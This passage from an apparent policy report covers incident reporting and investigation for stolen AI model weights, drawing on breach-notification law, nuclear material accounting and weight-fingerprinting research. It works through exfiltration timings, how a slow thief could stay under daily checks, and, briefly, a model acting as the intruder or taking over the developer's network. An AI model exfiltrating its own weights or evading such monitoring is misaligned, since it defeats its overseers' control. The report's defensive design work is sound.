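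That effect is modest and not very certain. The same researchers had earlier used data up to 2007 and estimated a reduction of only 2 per cent, as Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The complaints are also an imperfect measure. A draft by Romanosky and colleagues cites a survey in which 56 per cent of victims did not know how the thief had got their information, and only 12 per cent traced it to a company.

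The researchers chose not to count breaches because a notification law reveals breaches that companies would previously have kept quiet. Reported thefts of weights will probably rise for the same reason in the first years of a reporting duty, and both critics and supporters of the licence should be slow to draw conclusions from the increase.

The draft says notification could reduce identity theft because consumers who receive a notice can take precautions and companies that fear having to send one can invest in security. The 6.1 per cent reduction combines both effects. Only the second applies to a stolen model without much change, so it matters whether companies have good reason to fear disclosure.

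Hydari and colleagues tested this with weekly sales from 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks around the disclosure. Of these, 188 had a branch of Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles, so customers could easily switch. If customers had punished Home Depot, sales at those stores should have fallen relative to the other 114, but the researchers found no such fall.

Their title suggests more confidence than the results justify. Sales at the stores near a Lowe's could have fallen by about 16 per cent relative to the others without the study detecting it, because the standard error is large. The count of store visits is more precise and makes a relative fall of more than about 5 per cent unlikely. The method would also miss customers who stayed away from all the stores equally. Hydari and colleagues summarise other research, which found that customers of another retailer did spend less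 through the breached channel, although the effect faded and some of them moved to the retailer's other channel.

Studies of listed companies have had similar results. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2006 study in which share prices fell by 0.6 per cent on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but soon recovered. Pollution disclosure is a more encouraging precedent. After American factories had to publish their toxic emissions, the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions most.

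An AI developer's customers have even less reason to leave than Home Depot's had, because the thief has taken the developer's property rather than theirs, and the model they use works as well as before. So a licence probably can't rely on publicity to make developers careful, and will have to rely mainly on inspections and sanctions. The stronger argument for prompt notice is that other people can act on it. Hydari and colleagues mention a study that offers a little evidence for this, in which firms improved their security after researchers told them they were vulnerable.

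### A timetable for stolen weights

In the earlier example, a developer discovered on Monday morning that one terabyte of data had left its research network overnight. If its licence starts the reporting duty once a large transfer has gone unexplained for 24 hours, as suggested above, hour 0 is Tuesday morning. The stages in the timetable below come from NIS2, and the facts from Friday onwards are invented.

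| Time | What the developer knows | What it sends | What the licensing body can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Tuesday | The size, time and destination of the transfer, but no explanation for it | Nothing yet, unless data is still leaving | Nothing |
| Hour 24, Wednesday | It was not a backup. It used the account of a researcher on holiday, which could read the weights | Early warning of about a page | Ask intelligence agencies about the server; ask the hosting company to preserve its records; warn other developers about the address |
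| Hour 72, Friday | The intruder stole the login from the researcher's home computer. The account opened the weight files an hour before the transfer | First full report | Circulate the intruder's methods; start warning software maintainers; consider restrictions on the licence |
| Day 14 | The rented server passed the data on to a third country before it went dead | Update, within a day of learning this | Stop trying to recover the file; look for signs that somebody is running the model |
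| Day 33 | How the intruder got in and which defences failed, but still no proof of what the file contained | Final report | Check the repairs; change the security requirements for all licensees |

The licensing body's most valuable step on Wednesday is asking the hosting company to keep its records. Hosting companies routinely delete logs and reuse disks, so the records may be gone if the request arrives two weeks later. The developer could ask too, but the company might reasonably refuse to discuss a customer with a third party.

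A one-hour deadline would add little to this. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to leave a network at one gigabit per second, and about 13 minutes at ten. A developer that catches a transfer in progress should cut the connection itself, which is quicker than telling somebody else. But if the intruder controls the systems that would cut it, or if the model is the intruder, the developer may need outside help at once. A licence could require a phone call in those cases and leave the written warning for the next day.

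Nearly everything the licensing body needs in the early warning could already be in its files. For each model, the developer could register in advance the size of the smallest usable copy, how much hardware it takes to run, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities with the model's refusals removed. The register would have to be as secure as the weights, or nearly so, since it would tell a thief which model to steal. On Wednesday the developer would then only have to add these points:

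- which models the account could read
- how much data left, when, and where it went
- whether the intruder can still get in
- who else holds a copy of the same weights
- whom to call at any hour

The 72-hour report should describe the method of attack in terms that other companies can use. On CISA's new reporting form, which Mascellino describes, organisations state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. They record the attacker's actions using the categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour. A licensing body could adopt the same form and add questions about the weights, in particular whether the thief also has the model's architecture and the code to run it.

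It should also ask about encryption. The GDPR excuses a company from telling individuals about a breach if nobody without the key can read the data, and a similar rule makes some sense here. If the developer had encrypted the weights and is sure that the key is safe, the thief can't use the file. In the example, the intruder encrypted the data to hide it from the developer, so the encryption offers no protection. A developer could truthfully answer yes to "was the data encrypted?" in both cases.

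### Reports that interrupt or mislead

Security staff have good reason to complain about early reporting. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that one incident at an American utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. A listed developer that operates in Europe could similarly have reports due at 24 hours, 72 hours and four business days. Companies also told CISA that its proposed CIRCIA rule would flood it with reports of minor incidents, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026).

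To reduce the duplication, the European Commission proposed a single portal for the whole EU, on a principle that the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises as "report once, share many". The member states prefer one portal per country. The law firm White & Case (2026) expected even the single portal to have limited impact, because many incidents would also fall under laws outside it. It added that one notice can lead regulators in different countries to open separate proceedings over the same facts. A company that fears this will delay an early warning while its lawyers go over every word.

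A licence could avoid some of these problems. The early warning could go to one body, which would pass it to any other agency entitled to it. A named person outside the response team could write the warning. Until hour 72, the licensing body could ask follow-up questions only about immediate dangers. Writing a page of mostly known facts should then take one person an hour or two.

Some early warnings will still be wrong. Suppose the researcher comes back on Thursday and explains that she scheduled the transfer herself, to move her own training data to a server she had rented. She broke the rules, but nobody stole anything. By then the licensing body has contacted a hosting company and sent other developers an address to block, and it has to withdraw both messages. This is embarrassing but does far less harm than a late warning of a real theft, so the licence should not penalise a developer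 for a mistaken warning if it was given honestly and corrected promptly.

False reassurance is a worse error. Companies often announce that they have "no evidence" that an intruder took anything, but a company that kept no logs can truthfully say this as easily as one that looked carefully. The form should therefore have separate answers for "we checked and it did not happen" and "we do not know", which will be the honest answer to most questions in the first few days.

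Critics of data-breach laws, whom Romanosky and colleagues cite, also worry that consumers who receive too many notices will ignore them. A specialist office is less likely to ignore them, which is another reason to send the first notice only to that office.

### Confidential first, public later

A public announcement on Wednesday would alert the thief that the developer had noticed. If the thief still has access, they may destroy evidence or steal more before being shut out. Other developers may have the same weakness, and a detailed announcement would point other attackers to it. The developer would also be announcing a theft that it only suspects at that point.

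American law already has a confidential channel of this kind. Companies can report incidents to CISA voluntarily, and Mascellino notes that a federal programme can protect what they submit from disclosure. The reports also need protection from hackers. Under the Council of the EU's May draft, the EU-level website would direct companies to the right national portal but could not receive or store any notification, so a hacker who broke into it would find no incident reports. A licensing body could likewise keep its public website entirely separate from the system that holds reports of thefts.

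However, the company and the government both have incentives to keep too much confidential. OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system, and intelligence agencies often prefer to keep quiet so they can watch a thief for as long as possible. If outsiders never learn of a theft, they cannot judge whether the developer was careless or whether the licensing body had approved a poor security plan. The public bears some of the risk from a stolen model and has a claim to know about it, even if most people can do little in response.

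The SEC's rule offers a useful compromise. A company can delay disclosure on national security grounds only if the Attorney General finds in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by another 30 and, in extraordinary circumstances, by a final 60 for national security risks only. After those 120 days, the company would need the SEC's permission to delay further.

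A licence could work the same way, but with timing based on the developer's final report, due about a month after the theft came to light. When it files that report, the developer would publish a short notice naming the model and what the thief probably has. The notice would leave out how the intruder got in if other companies might still have the same weakness. The licensing body could postpone the notice for 30 days at a time, up to the same limit of 120 days, giving written reasons that a court or a legislative committee could examine.

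The two timetables could conflict. If a listed developer decides on Friday that the theft is material, the SEC's rule requires it to tell the public by the following Thursday, when the investigation has barely begun. The disclosure can omit technical details that would hamper the response, but the thief would still learn that the theft had been discovered. Lawmakers should therefore give the licensing body a quick way to ask the Attorney General for a delay, and otherwise accept that investors will sometimes hear first.

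The theft should be disclosed without delay once the weights are on a public website. Secrecy would then protect only the developer's reputation, and software maintainers and other defenders would lose time to prepare.

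## What nuclear rules on missing material can and cannot teach

Since the 1950s, nuclear regulators have had to deal with companies that cannot tell whether anyone has stolen from them. Factories handle plutonium and enriched uranium as powders, liquids and gases, and some of the material always ends up in pipes, filters and drains. A factory will therefore find material missing even if nobody has stolen any. Their rules for this problem are probably the best existing guide to handling suspected compromises of model weights. However, the rules depend on theft reducing the amount of material left, and copying a file leaves the original in place.

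### Balancing the books

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, inspects civil nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material into weapons. Its inspectors rely heavily on accounts that the operator keeps for each part of a site. For each accounting period, often about a year, the operator does the following:

1. Measure all the material in the area at the start.
2. Add everything that arrives.
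3. Subtract everything that leaves, including waste. This gives the amount that ought to be there.
4. Measure what is actually there at the end, and subtract that too.

"Material unaccounted for", or MUF, is the amount of nuclear material an area should hold according to its records, minus the amount the operator finds there. Suppose an area starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and sends out 7,900 kg. It should then hold 600 kg. If the operator finds only 570 kg, the MUF is 600 − 570 = 30 kg.

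In an area that holds only countable objects, such as sealed fuel rods, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other figure means someone has made a mistake or taken something. The IAEA expects a nonzero MUF in an area that handles powder or liquid, because instruments are imprecise and material that sticks to the inside of equipment is especially hard to measure. The MUF can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

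The IAEA judges whether a shortfall matters by comparing it with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for the uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A big plant cannot measure its plutonium to within 8 kg. When a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel balances its accounts, the IAEA expects an error with a standard deviation of about 1 per cent. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. In about one year in three, the accounts would be wrong by more than 80 kg even if nothing had been stolen.

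The IAEA therefore treats the MUF as a statistical test. It works out how large a figure measurement error alone could plausibly produce, and investigates anything larger. It chooses the threshold in advance to keep false alarms rare, for example at 1 per cent. At this plant the threshold would be about 186 kg, and the chance of an alarm would depend on the size of the theft as follows:

| Plutonium stolen in the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
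|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 1.3% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 9% |
| 186 kg | 23 | 50% |
| 320 kg | 40 | 95% |

A thief who took enough for a bomb would hardly change the odds of an alarm. The operator could lower the alarm threshold to 8 kg, which would catch half of all 8 kg thefts, but the alarm would also go off in 46 per cent of years without a theft. After each alarm the operator might have to stop production, clean out the equipment and measure everything again. People who have been through several false alarms will probably investigate the next one less thoroughly.

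Closing the books every month helps somewhat. The plant handles about 667 kg in a month, so the error falls to 6.7 kg, and the test would catch a sudden theft of 8 kg about 13 per cent of the time. But twelve tests a year also give an 11 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and a theft of 8 kg spread over the year, which the IAEA calls "protracted diversion", is as hard to detect as before. Adding up the MUF over several periods can reveal it, but an instrument that always reads slightly high or low can also produce a growing total.

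Because accounting is weak at large plants, the IAEA also uses seals and cameras. These can show that somebody opened a container or carried something out through a door, but they can't weigh plutonium.

### The one-hour call

American nuclear licensees have a much shorter reporting deadline than any AI developer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* requires anyone licensed to hold even one gram of plutonium or uranium-235 to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within an hour of discovering a loss, a theft or an attempted theft. A separate rule in the same code sets the same deadline at many facilities when there is "reason to believe", even without proof, that someone has stolen material or has tried or threatened to.

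The one-hour loss rule does not apply to "inventory difference quantities", the American term for MUF. A plant must phone within the hour if it finds an empty container where a full one should be, but not if its books are 30 kg short. This exception seems sensible, since no plant could explain a shortfall in an hour and most shortfalls are noise. It means the one-hour deadline applies only when somebody notices an event, such as a broken seal or a missing can.

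Reporting a theft within an hour is useful because the thief needs time to move and use the material. Stolen plutonium has to travel by road, and the police can look for the vehicle. The IAEA estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components takes another 7 to 10 days, and that starting from spent fuel takes one to three months. It uses these times to decide how quickly inspectors must be able to detect a loss. The equivalent for stolen weights is the time needed to load the file onto suitable hardware, which might be hours for a thief with a data centre ready.

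The IAEA's standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires a state to send the agency a special report without delay if it believes that there is or may have been a loss of nuclear material above an agreed limit. American law passes this duty on to the companies that hold the material. An older version of the rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Special reports*, covered "the possibility of loss". The current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special reports*, is narrower on its face, requiring an immediate phone call if there "is a loss" above the limit in the licence.

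Both versions have another trigger that would suit model weights very well. The company must also report unexpected changes in containment that make it *possible* to remove material without authority. If a wall has a hole in it, the company has to report the hole even if all the plutonium is still there. No current AI instrument has a rule like this. (Nuclear law also covers enemy attack, compensation and warnings to other states, but those rules have little to do with accounting.)

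### Missing uranium in Pennsylvania

In the 1960s, a factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania, lost track of enough uranium for several bombs. The factory belonged to the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), which made reactor fuel, mostly from uranium owned by the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States.

When the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote its rules for licensees in 1955, it decided not to require detailed accounting for nuclear material. According to the General Accounting Office's *Review of Accountability Controls* (1967), an audit for Congress, the AEC reasoned that a prudent business would protect valuable material if it had to pay for losses, and that severe criminal penalties would provide any further protection needed.

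In 1965 NUMEC could not return all the uranium it owed under a large contract with Westinghouse. That November the AEC's Division of Nuclear Materials Management sent a team to account for all the uranium the plant had handled since it opened in 1957. NUMEC had received 14,693 kg of uranium-235 and shipped 13,993 kg, and it had 522 kg on hand. That left 178 kg missing.

The team could account for 84.2 kg of the missing uranium. About 58 kg had gone down the drains and 16 kg up the chimneys. The team also allowed 5 kg for uranium that left on laundry and shoes, a figure it based on experience at another plant because NUMEC had no records of its own. The other 93.8 kg, nearly four significant quantities, remained unexplained.

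The team listed about 2,300 items and checked a random sample. It used gamma rays to estimate the uranium in 731 used air filters, 704 of which were not on NUMEC's inventory. NUMEC also dug up two pits where it had buried waste. Nobody could determine when or where in the plant the losses had occurred, because records of movements between departments were incomplete. Supervisors had also destroyed many production records, apparently by accident, during a clean-up at the time of a strike in early 1964.

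The numbers alone were not enough to show whether anyone had stolen the uranium. The IAEA's later standard for uranium fuel factories allows an error of 0.3 per cent, or 44 kg on NUMEC's total receipts. The unexplained loss was about twice that. A loss that large is suspicious, but an unusually dirty process with poor records might also produce it.

The AEC's team found no evidence of theft but could not rule it out. Suspicion later fell on Israel, with which NUMEC's president had close ties. The CIA reportedly found traces of enriched uranium near the Israeli nuclear site at Dimona that matched the output of the Ohio plant that supplied NUMEC. Victor Gilinsky and Roger Mattson, both former NRC officials, set out the circumstantial case in a 2010 article, which the Institute for Research: Middle Eastern Policy (2011) attached to a request for government records. Mattson's *The NUMEC Affair*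 calls the evidence of a theft "strong but not incontrovertible". Gilinsky, in *Sometimes Major Violations of Nuclear Security Get Ignored*, considers Israel's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* records that FBI agents told congressional auditors in 1978 that there was "no substantive proof". The Justice Department chose not to prosecute NUMEC's president.

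The most useful finding for a licensing body comes from a 1980 NRC study, which Gilinsky and Mattson quote. The study could not establish whether a theft had happened, "only that the system would not have been able to detect" one.

NUMEC paid for the uranium, but the payment was the price of the material and not a fine. It owed $1,134,849 under the Westinghouse contract. It later returned material worth about $301,000 and paid the rest, and the General Accounting Office put its total cash payments, including interest and use charges, at about $928,700. If somebody did take the uranium for a weapons programme, about $12,000 a kilogram was a low price, so the AEC's faith in financial responsibility looks misplaced. Relying on financial responsibility would make even less sense for an AI developer, which still has its model after a theft and owes nobody for the copy.

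The AEC also never gave NUMEC definite criteria for an adequate system of controls, according to the General Accounting Office. In its first survey, in October 1960, the AEC told NUMEC to set up controls that would show where losses occurred, and it was still recommending improvements in its survey report of January 1967. In between, it mostly relied on encouragement, and sometimes complimented the company on its progress after a brief visit. The AEC did not approve rules requiring licensees like NUMEC to submit written accounting procedures and take an inventory at least once a year until 1967. A security plan for model weights should therefore contain requirements that an inspector can check and a deadline for the developer to fix any failure.

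### A theft that leaves no gap

The accounts at Apollo were poor, but they at least showed that material was missing. The same calculation for model weights would not reveal a stolen copy. Suppose a developer starts the year with six copies of a model, makes two more, deletes three and counts five at the end. The books balance, and they would still balance if a thief had made a ninth copy on a server abroad.

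Counting copies is still worth doing. A count will reveal a stolen disk, just as it would reveal a missing fuel rod. More often, it would reveal an extra copy, such as one that an engineer made for a test and forgot to delete. A surplus in a nuclear plant usually means a measurement error, but a forgotten copy of the weights is a warning because it probably has weaker protection than the official ones.

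The nearest substitute for nuclear material accounting is to account for data that leaves the network holding the weights. A meter at the network's edge counts every outgoing byte. The developer then subtracts the transfers it can explain, and the remainder is a kind of material unaccounted for (MUF).

Nuclear plant operators, however, are unsure only of exactly how much plutonium they have, while an AI developer may not know what data is leaving its network. The developer can count the bytes exactly, but if the data is encrypted, the developer can't tell from outside whether it is a backup or the model. Better instruments would not help much. The developer has to allow fewer things to leave the network, so that anything else stands out.

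The speed of the connection matters even more. The one-terabyte file in the earlier example, a trillion weights at one byte each, would take about 2.2 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. If the developer capped outgoing data at 100 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 10 days.

| Outgoing limit | Time to take 1 terabyte | Gone after 1 hour | Gone after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All | All |
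| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 45% | All |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days | 0.4% | 10% |

Without a cap on outbound data, no reporting deadline can protect the file. Even if someone noticed the transfer the moment it began, a report one hour later would come after nearly half the file had gone. A report 24 hours later would come most of a day after the transfer had finished.

With the cap, the reporting deadline could matter. Suppose the developer checks its outgoing data at the end of each day. After the first day, the thief has 100 gigabytes. If the reporting duty starts once the transfer has gone unexplained for 24 hours, as suggested earlier, the thief has 200 gigabytes by then, and 300 when the early warning is due a day later. The developer should have cut the connection long before that. If it hasn't, or can't because the intruder controls it, the licensing body learns of the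 theft while 70 per cent of the file has yet to be copied out.

This result depends on how often the developer checks. If it checked only once a week, the thief would have 900 gigabytes by the time of the warning. If the thief can compress the model to half a byte per weight, the whole copy is 500 gigabytes and can be taken in five days, before the weekly check. A licence should therefore set the cap, the frequency of checks and the reporting deadline together. The choice between a 24-hour and a 72-hour reporting deadline matters little if a thief can copy the whole model out of the developer's network in two hours.

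### The patient thief

A thief who knows about the daily check will take less each day. Plutonium accounting is poor at detecting this kind of slow theft, but data accounting might do better. Suppose the unexplained part of a developer's outgoing data normally varies by about 5 gigabytes from day to day (one standard deviation). A thief who takes 10 gigabytes a day needs 100 days to copy the one-terabyte file. Random variations partly cancel out over time while the theft keeps adding up, so a running total would pass three standard deviations on the third day, with 30 gigabytes gone. At 1 gigabyte a day, detection would take about 225 days, but the thief would have less than a quarter of the file by then.

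Weights also lose value during a slow theft, while plutonium stays usable for thousands of years. Copying the whole file at 1 gigabyte a day would take nearly three years, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

These figures assume that unexplained traffic varies at random, which real traffic often doesn't. If an undocumented program sends out 10 gigabytes every night, it will look like a slow theft until somebody identifies it, and the staff may then get used to ignoring similar traffic. False alarms also increase with the number of tests. A developer that checked 20 parts of its network every day would make 7,300 tests a year. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which seems strict for a nuclear plant that checks its material balance once a year, would produce 73 false alarms for that developer. A threshold of three standard deviations would reduce that to about 10, and the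 developer could probably explain most of those within a day, before any report was due.

A harder problem is that the computers that run a model also have to send answers to customers. An answer of 750 words is about 4,500 bytes, so a cap of 100 gigabytes a day allows about 22 million of them. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would send 4.5 terabytes, several times the size of the model. The developer would have to split the service into 45 clusters, each with its own cap. An intruder who got into all 45 could then take a different piece from each and have the whole file in a little over five hours. So the developer also needs a cap on the combined total and some way to tell answers from other data. Pictures and video would make this harder, because they take up far more space than text and can hide more data.

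This may explain some of the disagreement among RAND's experts over limits on outgoing data. A cap looks easy to apply and effective on a research network that has no customers, but much less so on a public service. A licence could first require caps on research networks and storage, where developers also keep their unreleased models.

A network meter cannot detect model weights carried out on a disk. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, which, unlike plutonium, does not set off a radiation detector at the gate. Developers would still need locked server rooms, a ban on removable drives and searches at the door.

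### What a licence can borrow

The nuclear duty to report on suspicion transfers almost unchanged to model weights, and the rule on reporting gaps in security may be the most valuable part of it. A licence could require a developer to report when somebody has switched off the logs on a weight store, removed the cap on outgoing data or put a copy on an unapproved server, even if there is no sign of an intruder. These facts are easy to establish and hard to dispute. Routine mistakes would need an exception, perhaps for faults that the developer fixes within an hour and for which it still has complete records from another source.

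The nuclear practice of using seals and cameras also transfers to model weights. A seal is usually too weak to keep anyone out, but an inspector can see at a glance whether somebody has broken it. The equivalents for weights include physical seals on server racks, cameras in the room and access logs that staff can add to but not alter. These would be particularly useful after an alarm. Investigators at Apollo could not reconstruct events because the records were gone, whereas a developer with such logs could show that nobody had read the weight files on the night in question.

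IAEA inspectors check the operator's figures against their own measurements, and when material moves between sites, the agency compares what the sender says it shipped with what the receiver says arrived. A licensing body could check data transfers in a similar way quite cheaply, because the developer's internet provider or cloud company can count the same bytes. If the developer's log shows 60 gigabytes leaving in a day and the provider's shows 95, somebody may have tampered with the developer's log. An outside count would be especially valuable if a model had taken over part of the developer's network.

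Dividing the network into areas, each with its own daily balance, would also help. NUMEC's procedures divided its factory this way, but staff did not always enter transfers in the ledger, and the company took stock of the whole plant at once. It knew uranium was missing but not which process had lost it. A developer that kept one total for its entire company would have much the same problem.

Quantity thresholds transfer poorly to model weights. The 8 kg figure works because plutonium's usefulness is roughly proportional to its quantity, so 80 kg is enough for about ten bombs. Stealing one complete copy of a model's weights does nearly all the damage, since the thief can make more copies. A developer can use a threshold for outgoing data to decide when to start investigating, but the amount of data taken is a poor guide to how serious the event was, because a stolen twelve-character password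 may matter more than a terabyte of training data.

Recovering missing nuclear material has no equivalent for model weights. When police seize stolen plutonium, the thief no longer has it, but a thief who loses one copy of the weights may have others. Finding lost nuclear material can also show that there was no theft. When a later owner dismantled the Apollo plant, it recovered 95 kg of uranium-235 from the equipment and structures and estimated that another 31 kg remained in the concrete. That still left 337 kg unaccounted for over the plant's whole life, so the recovery did not clear NUMEC, though a full recovery would have. A developer cannot make a comparable search for missing weights, and finding its own copy intact does not show whether anyone copied it. If the developer cannot show from its logs that the file never left its systems, the safest assumption is that somebody else has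 it.

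## Investigating what was taken

An investigation is the developer's chance to show that nobody copied the weights. If the developer can't show that, it should at least establish which models the intruder could have copied, since that determines who needs a warning.

### The first days

In the running example, an intruder used a researcher's account to send one terabyte out of the research network, and the account had opened the weight files an hour earlier. A licence could require the developer to take these steps, roughly in this order:

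1. Disconnect the affected machines from the network but leave them switched on, since some malware exists only in a computer's memory and vanishes when the power goes off.
2. Stop all automatic deletion of logs, and copy the memory and disks of every machine the intruder may have touched.
3. Close all of the intruder's access at once. An intruder who notices one changed password may use another to destroy evidence.
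4. Reconstruct the route from the first break-in to the outgoing transfer.
5. List every model version that the intruder could have reached, along with related secrets such as source code and passwords.
6. State how confident it is that a copy left, and why.

Suppose the storage log shows that the account read all two terabytes of the developer's best model, and that a machine on the same network then ran at high load for half an hour. That is consistent with an intruder compressing the file to half its size before sending it. The intruder could have sent something else, but few other explanations fit the sizes so well. Investigators could fairly conclude that the model was probably stolen, though many investigations will not find enough evidence to conclude even that.

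### The key that Microsoft could not trace

In May 2023, hackers whom several investigators linked to the Chinese government began reading email accounts hosted by Microsoft, including those of the American commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. They forged digital passes with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Like model weights, a signing key is a secret file, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American panel that examined major cyberattacks.

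The State Department noticed unusual activity in its email systems on June 15, and a custom alert it had created went off the next day. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid extra. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had ordinary stolen passwords or a compromised device, and took ten days from the department's call to realise that somebody was forging authentication tokens. It then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the hackers had obtained the key, including that an insider had taken it when Microsoft created it and that the hackers had a quantum computer.

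Nine months later, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 it had announced that they had most probably found it in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of the key in a crash dump, and told the Board so in November. It corrected the public statement only in March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. It was still unclear whether the hackers had also taken other keys.

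Microsoft had two advantages that an AI developer would lack. The hackers had to present their forged passes to Microsoft's own servers, so they left traces there whenever they used the key. Microsoft could also cancel the key. The hackers switched to phishing almost at once, which suggested that the cancellation had worked. Someone who steals weights can run them on private computers and never contact the developer again.

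Other thefts will be hard to prove because an insider carried them out. If a researcher copies weights for an approved experiment and then copies them again for a buyer, both copies may look like routine work in the logs.

### How long to keep logs

Microsoft suspects that the hackers got the key through an earlier intrusion in 2021, but it has produced no specific evidence. Investigators often arrive after the useful records are gone. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days for both espionage and North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, malware that hides in network equipment, went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. In about half of all cases, the victim first learned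 of the intrusion from someone else.

These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered, so the real times are probably longer. Kutscher describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs. A company that kept its logs only that long would have lost the record of the intruder's first day in at least half of the espionage cases.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice recognise that relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of an incident, so they need to keep records beforehand. The Code's recital on this sets no retention period. A licence could require two years of logs for the weight store and for outgoing connections, which would cover even BRICKSTORM with some months to spare.

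Access logs are small, but recordings of outgoing data can be very large, since a connection of ten gigabits per second can carry 108 terabytes a day. With the cap of 100 gigabytes a day suggested earlier, a recording of everything that left the research network over two years would take up at most 73 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard disks. The recording would help most if the developer allowed out only traffic it could decrypt.

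### What defence contractors must do

American defence contractors must already preserve evidence for the government under *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (DFARS, 2024), a clause in the Defense Department's purchasing rules. A contractor that discovers an incident affecting sensitive military information must search for signs of compromise and identify the computers, data and accounts involved. It must report within 72 hours and hand over any malware it isolates. It must also keep exact copies of the affected systems and relevant recordings of network traffic for at least 90 days after reporting. If the department asks, the contractor must give it access to anything else needed for a forensic analysis.

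The Department of Defense chose 90 days to give itself time to request the evidence or decline it. If it wants the evidence, it next conducts a damage assessment. Under the accompanying procedure, DFARS PGI's *DoD damage assessment activities*, the contractor sends its copies to the department's Cyber Crime Center. The office whose information was at stake eventually writes a report on what it did to "close out the cyber incident". Under the parallel procedure for cloud services, also in DFARS PGI, the contractor receives a copy of the findings.

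For model weights, the most useful part of the clause is its definition of "compromise", which includes cases where unauthorised copying "may have occurred". A contractor therefore has these duties even if nobody has proved a theft.

A licensing body would have to extend the ninety-day period for keeping evidence, because a stolen model might not surface for a year. The developer should keep the evidence until the case closes, and for some years after that if theft has not been ruled out. The licensing body would also have to change the rules on copying servers, because an exact copy of a server that holds weights contains the weights. Sending one copy to a forensic firm and another to the government would create two new places to steal the model from. Investigators could instead work at the developer's site, or take copies in which each weight file is replaced by a hash, a short code calculated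 from the file's contents.

### Recognising a stolen model

Sometimes the best evidence comes from elsewhere, when someone offers a model that seems suspiciously similar to the stolen one. Fingerprinting methods test whether one model derives from another. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) groups them by whether they compare the models' weights, internal activity or answers. Comparing weights requires a copy of the suspect file, perhaps from a seized server, but anyone who can query the suspect model can compare answers.

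Comparing weights is a very reliable way to tell whether two models are related, because training starts from random numbers and traces of them survive nearly everything done to the model afterwards. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) measures how closely two models' tables of word representations line up and calculates how likely such a match would be by chance. This method made no errors on LeaFBench, a standard test set of related and unrelated models. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to two models' weights, the models became useless before they could no longer be identified.

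This method should also help distinguish theft from distillation. Zhang and Goldstein found no significant match between models trained from different random starting points, even when the training data was the same. A distilled model with its own random starting point should therefore look unrelated to the model it imitates. However, the method can't yet determine which of several related models is the closest relative, so it might confirm a theft without showing which version the thief took.

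Fingerprinting error rates depend heavily on which models researchers test. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that perfectly separated related from unrelated models on 29 pairs. On a broader set of 120 pairs, the method identified 27 of the 30 related pairs but wrongly matched 4 of the 90 unrelated ones.

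If the suspect model runs on someone else's servers, investigators can only ask it questions. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, chose 40 multiple-choice questions that the original model consistently gets wrong and checked whether the suspect made the same mistakes. In a trial on 770 pairs of models, with the cutoff set so that 1 per cent of unrelated pairs were wrongly matched, the test identified 87.8 per cent of the related pairs.

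Four older methods caught between 7 and 19 per cent in the same test. One had done far better in its own evaluation. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) reports that the method caught roughly 88 to 97 per cent of derived models, with almost no false matches. Much of the gap seems to come from the format of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues often took a fingerprint using plain text and then prompted the suspect model through a chat format, as an investigator might have to. When they used plain text throughout, the best of the older methods caught 81.6 per cent.

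The developer, unlike an outsider, also knows the order in which the model was trained on its data. Models retain recent examples slightly better than old ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a suspect model predicted the original's training texts better the later they had appeared in training. For all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the chance of so strong a pattern in an unrelated model was at most about one in 100 million. A licence should therefore require developers to keep a record of the training order, which costs little. A match would not rule out distillation, because a distilled model isn't independent of the original either.

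#### Fine-tuning and disguise

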